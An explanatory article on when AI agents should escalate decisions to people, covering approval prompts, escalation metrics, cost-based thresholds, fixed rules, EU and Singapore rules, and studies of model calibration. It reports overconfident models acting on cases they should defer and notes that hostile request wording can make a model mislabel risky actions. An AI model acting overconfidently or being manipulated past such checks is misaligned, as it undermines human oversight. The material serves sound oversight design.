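# Escalation to human reviewers in AI agent products

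## What does it mean for an AI agent to escalate a decision?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can take actions as well as write text, such as running commands on a computer, changing a booking or paying out a refund. An agent escalates a decision when it, or a system that monitors it, passes the decision to a person. Companies build escalation into their products because agents make mistakes and some mistakes are hard to undo. But escalation takes people's time, and an agent that escalated every decision would save nobody any work.

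Take a programmer who has asked a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads the files, finds the fault and proposes a command that would download a package from the internet. Work stops. The command appears on the screen, and the programmer allows or refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works like this in its Manual mode, where, as Anthropic documents, it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. (Newer versions start in "auto mode" instead, with a second model reviewing most of these actions in the user's place.)

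*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support desk at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where an AI agent answered customers. An algorithm followed each of the agent's chats and alerted a human worker when the request went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. The worker then took over the chat and finished it.

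The programmer answers one question and the agent continues the task, while the Taobao worker takes over the whole case and deals with a customer who may already be upset.

### Kinds of escalation

An agent uses an approval prompt, like the one on the programmer's screen, to ask a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses these prompts. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, and an approval policy determines when it must ask before taking actions such as leaving the sandbox or using the network. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Choosing the second option also changes the rule for future cases.

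An agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks a fact or reaches a choice that belongs to the user, and often there is no proposed action to refuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to sort 500,000 completed Claude Code turns by the reason the agent stopped. The agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of them, gathering diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and asking for missing credentials or access in 12%. In another 11% it was requesting approval, so clarifying questions are not fully distinct from approval prompts.

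In a handoff, a person takes over the whole case, as on Taobao. In a referral to a specialist queue, only one decision, such as whether a claim looks fraudulent, goes to staff with the knowledge or authority to make it. Staff may not be available when the request arrives, so it has to include everything they need to decide. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a review request contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. It also recommends a timeout, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. Without a timeout, an agent can wait indefinitely for a response.

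In the narrow sense, an agent escalates a decision when it hands that decision to a person. AWS sorts actions into those the agent performs alone, those it performs while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. Only the approval tier involves escalation, because a notification leaves the decision with the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation more broadly: the agent suspends its work and waits for a higher authority, which may be a human, a more authorised agent or an external workflow. The narrow definition is more useful for counting the demands on people's attention, because it excludes actions that a second model clears.

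### Who starts it, and who receives it

An agent can escalate a decision itself because its confidence is low or its instructions are unclear, or a fixed rule can trigger escalation regardless of the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two by requiring escalation if the estimated probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than the agent may spend on its own. Only the probability depends on a judgement about the agent's reliability, so an agent that is 99.9% sure about an irreversible deletion still has to escalate.

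A customer can start an escalation by asking for a person. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* counts these requests separately from escalations triggered by a business rule (a customer wants to transfer more than $25,000) and those that follow a breakdown (three failed attempts at the same task). This distinction is useful because the system is working as designed when it escalates the transfer, while three failures usually mean that the customer is stuck. A monitoring system can also intervene, as the Taobao algorithm does, and so can a human supervisor. Taobao's workers could take over a chat on their own judgement before the algorithm raised an alert.

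The reviewer is whoever receives the escalation, and reviewers work in very different conditions. The programmer knows the task and bears the consequences, but the prompt interrupts their other work. Paid staff review cases as their job, but they start each one without knowing its background and often have others open. Taobao's workers were remote gig workers whom Alibaba paid largely by the number of chats, and across the study they had about three chats open at once. Staff also have a limited capacity, which is the number of cases they can examine properly in a given time. At eight minutes a case, one person can review at most 60 in an eight-hour day.

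### Four possible outcomes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes without asking is also a decision not to escalate. Each case therefore falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the agent acted or escalated and whether it was right or wrong. For an escalated case, "right" and "wrong" refer to what the agent would have done if it had not escalated.

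| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Not escalated** | The agent acts correctly and nobody spends time on it | The error takes effect: a miss |
| **Escalated** | A person spends time on a decision that was already good: a false alarm | A person has the chance to stop the error |

Over-escalation means sending people a group of cases when the burden of reviewing them outweighs the harm from the errors it prevents, judged by what was knowable beforehand. An unnecessary review, in the lower left cell, is therefore not always over-escalation. Suppose an agent gets eight out of ten refund requests right and can't tell which two are wrong. Anyone who wants to stop both errors must review all ten, including the eight that didn't need it. Under-escalation means letting the agent act on cases that a person should have seen, or passing them on too late. A single missed error, in the upper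 right cell, doesn't prove under-escalation. If an agent is right 99 times in 100, checking all hundred cases to catch the one error may not be worth the effort.

The table has no separate cell for late escalations. A handoff that reaches a worker after the customer has lost patience goes in the lower-right cell, with errors that someone stopped in time, even though some of the harm has already happened.

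Some cells are also easier for a company to fill in than others. Reviewers see the escalated cases and can record whether the agent's proposal was good. Nobody looks at the cases the agent completed alone unless a customer complains or the company has a person check a random selection of them, called an audit sample.

### An invented refund agent

An invented example with numbers makes these distinctions easier to handle. Suppose a shop's agent decides whether to pay refund requests, and it handles 1,000 a day. Each wrong decision, whether to pay or to refuse, costs the shop $40. Each review costs $4, because the reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends eight minutes on it. Assume for now that the reviewer corrects every wrong decision they review, although no real reviewer does.

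The agent attaches a confidence to each decision, and by confidence the cases fall into four groups.

| Group | Cases a day | Accuracy | Wrong decisions to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 600 | 98% | 12 |
| Confident | 250 | 92% | 20 |
| Unsure | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Very unsure | 50 | 60% | 20 |

Without human review, the agent would make 72 wrong decisions a day. The smallest group accounts for as many of these errors as the group five times its size.

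The shop can set an escalation threshold, a confidence level below which a case goes to a person. Raising the threshold sends more cases to people. This works as intended only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so it should be right in nine out of ten cases where it states 90% confidence. An agent can be calibrated without being accurate. The refund agent is right only 60% of the time in its weakest group, but if it states 60% confidence there, it is perfectly calibrated for that group. If it stated 95% for the 100 unsure cases, it would still get 20 of them wrong, and a threshold of 90% would send none of those 20 to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe how overconfident models act on decisions they should have deferred, while underconfident models escalate decisions they could have handled.

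### The common measures

The escalation rate is the number of escalated cases divided by all the cases the agent handled, so it depends on what counts as a case. Google Cloud counts conversations. For coding agents the unit is often a single action, and the choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it. In manual mode all 720 would have interrupted the user, a rate of 7.2% of actions. With a second model reviewing the requests, 713 went ahead and 7 were denied. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Those three stops are 0.03% of all actions, 0.4% of the requests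 to leave the sandbox and 43% of the denials.

Even when the denominator is fixed, the escalation rate does not show which of the four cells the cases are in. If the refund agent escalates 150 of its 1,000 cases, the rate is 15% regardless of which 150 it escalates.

| Cases sent to a person | Escalated, agent wrong | Escalated, agent right | Not escalated, agent wrong | Not escalated, agent right |
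|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two unsure groups | 40 | 110 | 32 | 818 |
| A random draw | 11 | 139 | 61 | 789 |
| 150 very confident cases | 3 | 147 | 69 | 781 |

The escalation rate is 15% in every row, so a manager who watched only the rate would see no difference between them. In the top row, people get the chance to stop more than half of the day's errors, while in the bottom row they stop three.

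Prevalence, the share of cases shown to a reviewer that are really harmful or wrong, also falls from 27% in the top row to 2% in the bottom row. The approval rate, the share of approval prompts that reviewers accept, rises as prevalence falls. If the refund escalations were approval prompts, a perfect reviewer would accept 73% of them in the top row and 98% in the bottom row. A high approval rate can therefore come from a careful reviewer who sees almost only harmless cases, or from a reviewer who has stopped reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for that loss of attention as prompts repeat. The rate also depends on what people are approving. Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

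Customer service teams often prefer the containment rate, the share of customer conversations that end without a person taking part. Like the escalation rate, it does not distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. It also counts a customer who gave up the same as one whose problem the bot solved, as Kaizo's *What Is Containment Rate?* notes. Some dashboards try to separate the two. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API* has separate metrics for abandoned sessions and for contained sessions after which the user did not call back within 24 hours. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* also lists abandoned sessions separately, but a session counts as resolved if the user is offered the closing survey and leaves without answering.

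All of these figures can stay the same despite drift, which is a change after launch in the cases an agent receives, in the right answers to them, or in the agent itself. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the agent. The agent keeps refusing requests made on day 45, with the same high confidence as before. Because its confidence never falls below the threshold on these requests, the escalation rate stays at 15%, and only complaints or an audit sample reveal the errors.

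## Where should the threshold be set?

To set an escalation threshold, a company has to weigh the cost of a review against the cost of an error. Suppose a shop's agent is 85% confident in its decision on a refund request, and its confidence is accurate. If the agent acts alone, it has a 15% chance of making a $40 error, which costs the shop $6 on average. A review costs $4, so the shop should escalate. At 95% confidence, the average cost of acting alone falls to $2, and the shop would lose money by reviewing.

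The break-even point lies where the two costs are equal:

(1 − confidence) × error cost = review cost

Solving for confidence gives the rule, which is to escalate when

confidence < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

For the refund agent, the threshold is 1 − 4/40, or 90%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a company whose reviews cost $400 and errors cost $4,000 would also use 90%. The threshold falls to 50% if an error costs twice as much as a review, and rises to 99% if it costs a hundred times as much. If an error costs less than a review, the threshold is below zero, so no case is worth escalating.

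*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) traces the rule to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition, the sorting of inputs into categories by a program. Chow let the program decline to answer, which researchers now call the reject option. If the penalty for an error is 1, the best policy is to decline whenever the most probable answer has a probability below 1 minus the penalty for declining. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow also showed that the error rate of a system following this rule can be calculated directly from how its reject rate changes with the threshold.

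DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the rule to language-model agents. They prove that, for a perfectly calibrated agent, 1 minus the cost ratio is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They then suppose that the agent misjudges its accuracy by a constant amount. An agent that overstates its confidence by 15 points, with a threshold of 90%, escalates only the cases where its real accuracy is below 75%. Understated confidence raises the effective threshold instead. Either way, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. (Real models do show such biases, and they differ from one model to the next.)

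### The refund agent's daily costs

With the perfect reviewer assumed so far, the shop's daily costs depend on how many of the four confidence groups it sends to people.

| Groups sent to a person | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 72 | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Very unsure | 50 | $200 | 52 | $2,080 | $2,280 |
| Very unsure and unsure | 150 | $600 | 32 | $1,280 | $1,880 |
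| All but the very confident | 400 | $1,600 | 12 | $480 | $2,080 |
| All | 1,000 | $4,000 | 0 | $0 | $4,000 |

The 90% threshold costs the least. Each of the three less confident groups contains 20 errors, which together cost $800, but the groups differ in size. Finding those 20 errors costs $200 in the very unsure group, $400 in the unsure group and $1,000 in the confident group, so reviewing the confident group costs more than it saves. Reviewing everything removes every error but costs the shop $1,120 a day more than having no reviewers.

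The table also shows what a biased agent costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's proof treats confidence as spread over a continuous range, but the refund agent's cases have only four confidence levels, so a small bias doesn't change which cases it escalates. The agent can understate its confidence by 2 points, or overstate it by almost 10, without moving a group across the 90% threshold. If it overstates by 15 points, it handles the unsure cases itself, and the daily cost rises from $1,880 to $2,280. If it understates by 5 points, it reports 87% confidence on the confident cases and sends 250 more requests to people, which raises the daily cost to $2,080.

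Reviewers can be the most expensive part of such a system. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25% for the use of the model. The $4 in the refund example covers only the reviewer's wages. A realistic review cost would also include an amount for the customer's wait, which would make escalating more expensive and lower the threshold.

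### When the costs are hard to name

Some companies cannot put a price on a review or an error, for instance when a review takes an hour of a nurse's time and an error causes an injury. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's approach with two that don't need a review cost. A company can set the share of cases that the system must handle alone and minimise the errors among them, or it can set an acceptable error rate and let the system handle as many cases as possible within it. The paper proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, in which the cases with the highest expected loss go to a person, though the cut-off point differs.

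A fixed share suits a shop with limited staff. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this version when the bottleneck is how fast people can process cases, and credits Chow's 1957 paper with solving it too. Suppose the shop has two reviewers who can examine 120 cases a day between them. They should take all 50 very unsure cases and 70 of the 100 unsure ones. The agent is equally confident about all 100, so the shop has to pick the 70 at random. Franc and colleagues' solution includes the same kind of random draw for cases on the boundary. The day costs $2,000. Paying someone to review the other 30 unsure cases would cost $120 and prevent six errors worth $240, so the shop has too few reviewers.

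Suppose the shop instead promises that at most 3% of the agent's unreviewed decisions will be wrong. The agent can keep all 600 very confident cases and 120 of the confident ones, and the other 280 cases go to people. This costs $1,984 a day, $104 more than the cheapest policy. The target makes the shop pay $4 each to review some cases with an 8% chance of error, as if an error cost $50 rather than $40.

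Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use another method, conformal prediction, to reach an error target. For each possible answer, the method measures how unusual the new case would look among past cases if that answer were right. It keeps the answers that don't make the case look too unusual. For a refund request, it may keep "pay", "refuse", both or neither. The agent acts only when exactly one answer is left. In the strictest version, the right answer is missing from the kept set in exactly the share of cases the user chose, say 5%, whatever the distribution of cases.

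But that 5% is a share of all cases, including those the agent escalates. A set containing both answers is never wrong, so all the errors fall in the cases that end with one answer. If those make up half of all cases, the agent is wrong in 10% of the cases it decides alone. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used inconsistent formulas for the error rate in single-answer cases. The guarantee also requires past and new cases to be interchangeable, which stops being true once the shop changes its return period.

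### Reviewers who make mistakes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the one the human would choose, so the human is never wrong in their model. The threshold for real reviewers also depends on how they work.

In a handoff, the reviewer usually decides the case afresh. Call the probability that they decide correctly q. An escalated case now costs the review plus the reviewer's own errors, so the shop should escalate when

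review cost + (1 − q) × error cost < (1 − confidence) × error cost

Dividing by the error cost gives a threshold of q, the reviewer's accuracy, minus the cost ratio. If the refund shop's reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 95% − 10%, or 85%. The agent should keep the confident cases, even though it is right on 92% of them and the reviewer would be right on 95%, because the extra accuracy is worth only $1.20 a case, less than the cost of a review. On the very confident cases, the reviewer would make 30 errors, compared with the agent's 12.

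An approval prompt works differently, because the person starts from the agent's proposal and looks for something wrong with it. Suppose that this reviewer never overturns a correct decision and catches a share d of the wrong ones. A review then prevents an error only if the agent was wrong and the reviewer notices, so it pays when

review cost < d × (1 − confidence) × error cost

and the threshold becomes 1 − review cost ÷ (d × error cost). With d at 0.4, reviewing a wrong decision saves $16 on average and not $40, and the threshold is 1 − 4/16, or 75%. Only the very unsure group, at 60% accuracy, is then worth sending.

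| Groups sent to a person | Perfect reviewer | Decides afresh, right 95% of the time | Checks the agent's answer, catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,880 | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Very unsure | $2,280 | $2,380 | **$2,760** |
| Very unsure and unsure | **$1,880** | **$2,180** | $2,840 |
| All but the very confident | $2,080 | $2,880 | $3,520 |
| All | $4,000 | $6,000 | $5,728 |

The bold figures mark the cheapest policy for each reviewer. Review saves the shop $120 a day with the weak reviewer and $1,000 a day with the perfect one. If the reviewer caught 25% of errors or fewer, sending any group to review would not save money.

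By this formula, the shop should send reviewers fewer cases if they miss errors, although a manager may want to send more to be safe. The shop would do better to improve the reviews. If reviewers took 16 minutes a case instead of eight and caught 80% of errors instead of 40%, the threshold would stay at 75%, because the cost and benefit of each review would both double, but the daily total would fall from $2,760 to $2,640. The catch rate would also probably change with the number of cases, since reviewers tire.

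### Tasks with many steps

A refund request calls for one decision, but a coding agent may take dozens of steps and could ask for help at any of them. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for such multi-step tasks. A "junior" model works through a task and, at each step, estimates the probability that its finished answer will be right. It can hand the task to a "senior" at any point. In the paper, the senior is always a stronger model, although the formula would also apply to a person.

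At step t of a task with T steps, the junior compares two costs. Escalating now costs γ, the one-off price of calling the senior, plus (1 − q) × L, where q is the probability that the senior answers correctly and L is the cost of a wrong final answer. Finishing alone costs κ for each of the remaining T − t steps, plus L times the probability that the junior turns out to be wrong. The junior should therefore escalate when its estimated probability of success is below

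q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L

The first two terms are the threshold for a reviewer who decides from scratch, where γ is the review cost. The last term is the money saved by abandoning the task early. It shrinks with every step and is zero at the end.

When the reviewer is a person, the last term, the cost of the agent's remaining steps, has little effect on the threshold. Suppose the refund agent has 20 steps left at one cent each, an error costs $40, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. Including the 20 cents for the remaining steps raises the threshold from 85% to 85.5%. The term matters more when the reviewer is also a model, because the cost of a few dozen steps can then approach the cost of escalating.

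The formula is flawed, Shaikh points out, because it assumes that the junior must either escalate now or finish alone, when it could also take one more step and then decide with better information. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, comparing the cost of escalating at each step with the cost of taking one more step and then making the best decision. In a simulation of 40,000 tasks with 40 steps each, the simple formula set a first-step threshold of 83%. The junior's chance of success at the outset was only 60%, so it handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. The best policy kept the threshold between 2% and 8% for almost the whole task and raised it to 75% at the last step. It escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% of answers right, compared with 68% and 93.4% under the simple formula.

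Those very low early thresholds make sense only if delaying escalation does no harm. In Shaikh's model, an error does no harm until the final answer. But an agent that deletes files or sends emails along the way can do damage at step 5, so a developer should not use them for actions that take effect immediately.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks, with a small Qwen coding model as the junior and a larger one as the senior. The junior escalated as soon as its estimated chance of success dropped below a fixed threshold. This policy reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens (word fragments) than one that let the junior finish before deciding whether to escalate. The experiment did not test the changing threshold, and it covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks.

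Both q formulas assume that the senior is equally reliable on every case, and the same experiment casts doubt on this. The larger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed. Tasks that are hard for the small model are often hard for the larger one too. Human reviewers may also be less reliable on cases that are hard for a model, so a company should measure q on the cases it escalates. If the refund shop's reviewer were right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on the very unsure cases, reviewing that group would gain the shop nothing.

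Shaikh considers poor calibration more dangerous than a poorly chosen threshold. In another simulation, some tasks the junior would fail produced the same signals as tasks it would solve. As the share of these misleading failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior's escalation rate also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, because it became more confident as it became less reliable.

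### Errors that cost different amounts

So far every refund error has cost $40. Suppose instead that an error costs $10 on 900 of the day's requests and $310 on the other 100, so the average is still $40. Assume also that the agent's confidence is distributed the same way over small and large requests, and that the reviewer is perfect again.

A single threshold of 90% still sends 150 cases a day to reviewers and costs $1,880. The right threshold for small requests is 1 − 4/10, or 60%, and the agent's accuracy doesn't fall below that in any group. For large requests it is 1 − 4/310, or 98.7%, which is higher than the agent's accuracy even in its very confident group. The best policy is therefore to review all 100 large requests and none of the small ones. This costs $1,048, with $400 for reviews and $648 for errors, and reviewers see 50 fewer cases a day. The number of wrong decisions doubles,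 from 32 to about 65, but the shop's total cost falls by 44% because all the remaining errors are on small requests.

Review costs can also differ between cases, since a suspected fraud takes longer to examine than a missing receipt. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general form of Chow's rule, in which each case has its own rejection cost and therefore its own threshold.

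Even with equal costs, a single threshold can fail because the agent's confidence is more reliable for some decisions than for others. Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category of answer, which did better than Chow's rule at classifying remote-sensing images. If the refund agent were well calibrated when it pays but overconfident when it refuses, the shop would want a higher threshold for refusals.

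### Why products also use fixed rules

With unequal costs, the refund shop's best policy was a fixed rule that a person reviews every large request, whatever the agent's confidence. Many products have similar rules based on the type of action, the amount of money or whether the action is reversible. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a baseline that lets agents read data on their own, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders.

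One reason to prefer a fixed rule is that nobody can verify very high confidence. If an error would cost the shop $40,000, the cost rule gives a threshold of 99.99%. An agent with that accuracy averages one error in 10,000 cases, so the shop would have to check ten days of requests to expect a single error, and many more days to tell 99.99% from 99.9%.

Manipulation is another reason to use fixed rules, because a customer can word a refund request to convince a model that the case is routine. AWS warns that hostile content could lead a model to mark a risky request as low-risk, and it recommends leaving the final classification to fixed logic. A model may contribute an assessment, but the fixed logic has to recheck it. A rule that sends every payment above $300 to a person applies however persuasive the request is.

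Fixed rules can also catch unfamiliar cases. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where several answers are plausible, from novel ones, which resemble little or nothing in the training data. A confidence threshold suits ambiguous cases, but it may miss a novel one if the agent is confident without good reason. The shop might therefore send every request about a newly introduced product to a person for the first few weeks.

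Reversibility affects the threshold because it changes how much harm an error does. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can complain and the shop can pay the next day. If it pays a fraudster, the money is probably gone. The total harm from a reversible error is the harm done before someone notices it plus the work of undoing it, so it stays small only if someone will notice. Deleting data without a backup can't be undone even if someone notices, and many designers would rather require approval for every such deletion than estimate the harm each could do.

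The drawback of fixed rules is that they don't use the information the agent has. If a mistake in a low-risk change would do less harm than the time lost to reviewing it, a person should never have to approve it, yet AWS's baseline requires a reviewer for all low-risk changes. AWS itself warns of approval fatigue if every action is reviewed. To avoid this, it allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operations once and later operations that match it go ahead. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making sure it can be audited and withdrawn. For riskier operations, it recommends either ruling out standing approvals or requiring people to renew them regularly. It advises against standing approvals that cover a whole type of operation without limits, because they remove human oversight from every operation of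 that type.

Most products will need both fixed rules and a confidence threshold. In The Business Times, Pan lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as the factors that should decide when a bank's agent stops for a person. Only uncertainty relates to the agent's confidence. He also argues that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, a benefit the cost formula leaves out.

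### Rules set by law and supervisors

A legal duty to involve a person applies regardless of the agent's confidence or the cost of review. In the European Union, the broadest such duty comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. Refusing a $40 refund would rarely have a significant enough effect to qualify.

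Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, the affected person starts this kind of escalation, often after the agent has decided. A company can comply without reviewing every case in advance, but it needs staff who can reopen a case and change the outcome.

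Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. Article 14 sets no confidence threshold and does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

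These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a few days earlier the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and Article 14 is in that chapter. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to be covered, but an agent that approves consumer loans probably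 is.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has addressed agents more directly in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a framework it developed with financial and payments companies and published on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for instance by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes how it works. One component confirms the agent's identity and what it is authorised to do, and another stores the rules that apply to it. An engine checks each proposed action against those rules before the agent carries it out, and a log records every decision. The possible results include automatic execution, execution with a flag for review, and a pause, which is the only one of the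 three that counts as escalation in the narrow sense.

SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk management, which Pan also describes, urge financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. This leaves each bank to decide which payments are large enough to hold for human review.

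## Can the agent or a second model tell when a person is needed?

A rule that holds every payment above $300 for human review is easy to apply because the request includes the amount. A confidence threshold instead requires an estimate of the probability that the agent's decision is right. A company can rely on the agent's own estimate or have a second model check the agent's proposed action.

### An experiment on self-judgement

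DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models judge their own decisions, using a larger and a smaller model each from OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The models predicted decisions that people had already made, so the researchers knew the right answers. The four main datasets covered whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

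Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case, gave its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it was given that prediction and had to either act on it or escalate to a person.

In most runs, the first turn also included a statement about accuracy, which the researchers call a signal. For a loan application, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, so a model that predicts approval for such an applicant should be right about 91% of the time. Whether a model escalates normally depends on both its estimate of its own accuracy and how high that estimate must be before it acts alone. Because the signal supplied the accuracy, the researchers could measure the threshold separately.

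For each model, they plotted the escalation rate against accuracy, fitted a straight line and found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the cases. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
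| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the cases even if it were always right.

The models had no information about costs in these runs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. Under the cost rule, a 53% threshold would suit a task where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and a 91% threshold would suit one where it costs about eleven times as much. Those two thresholds come from two sizes of the same OpenAI model, so a company that swapped one for the other to save money would also change its escalation policy without editing any setting. Size doesn't predict which model will be more cautious, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

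The differences would be expensive for the invented refund shop. If its agent strictly applied a threshold of 53%, it would escalate nothing and cost the shop $2,880 a day. At 91%, it would escalate the 150 unsure and very unsure cases, for the lowest total cost, $1,880. With a threshold over 100%, people would review all 1,000 requests, at a cost of $4,000.

Real models are less consistent than that. All eight escalated less as accuracy rose, but for several of them the rate did not fall steadily. The subject of a case can also affect how often models escalate. On a fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, six of the models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the signal made little difference.

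### Do the models know how accurate they are?

The researchers then removed the signal and recorded how often each model escalated. To infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy, they found the signaled accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan cases without a signal, and had also escalated 30% when the signal put its accuracy at 85%, they took 85% as its estimate.

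They did this for 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, such as applicants with high credit scores. In 201 of them (66%), the model was overconfident. On average the models were right in 75% to 80% of cases, while their inferred estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B.

An average can also hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. An agent like this would look calibrated on a dashboard even if it were sending people cases it handled well and keeping cases it got wrong.

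These estimates are indirect because the models did not output confidence levels. Where a model's escalation rate both rose and fell as accuracy increased, the same rate could match several accuracy levels, so any single gap is approximate.

An overconfident model doesn't necessarily have a low threshold for acting without a person. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated most of its cases. A company therefore has to measure both how well a model estimates its accuracy and how high that estimate has to be before the model acts.

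### Teaching a model the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the best policy is to escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. The models still had the signal. The researchers varied how much the models reasoned before answering and scored how often each one followed the best policy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
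|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores in the first row don't fairly measure the models' judgement, because the models could not have known the cost ratio. Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its score didn't improve. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the cost statement alone, possibly because OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning. The last two rows are less certain because the runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

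Even in its best condition, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

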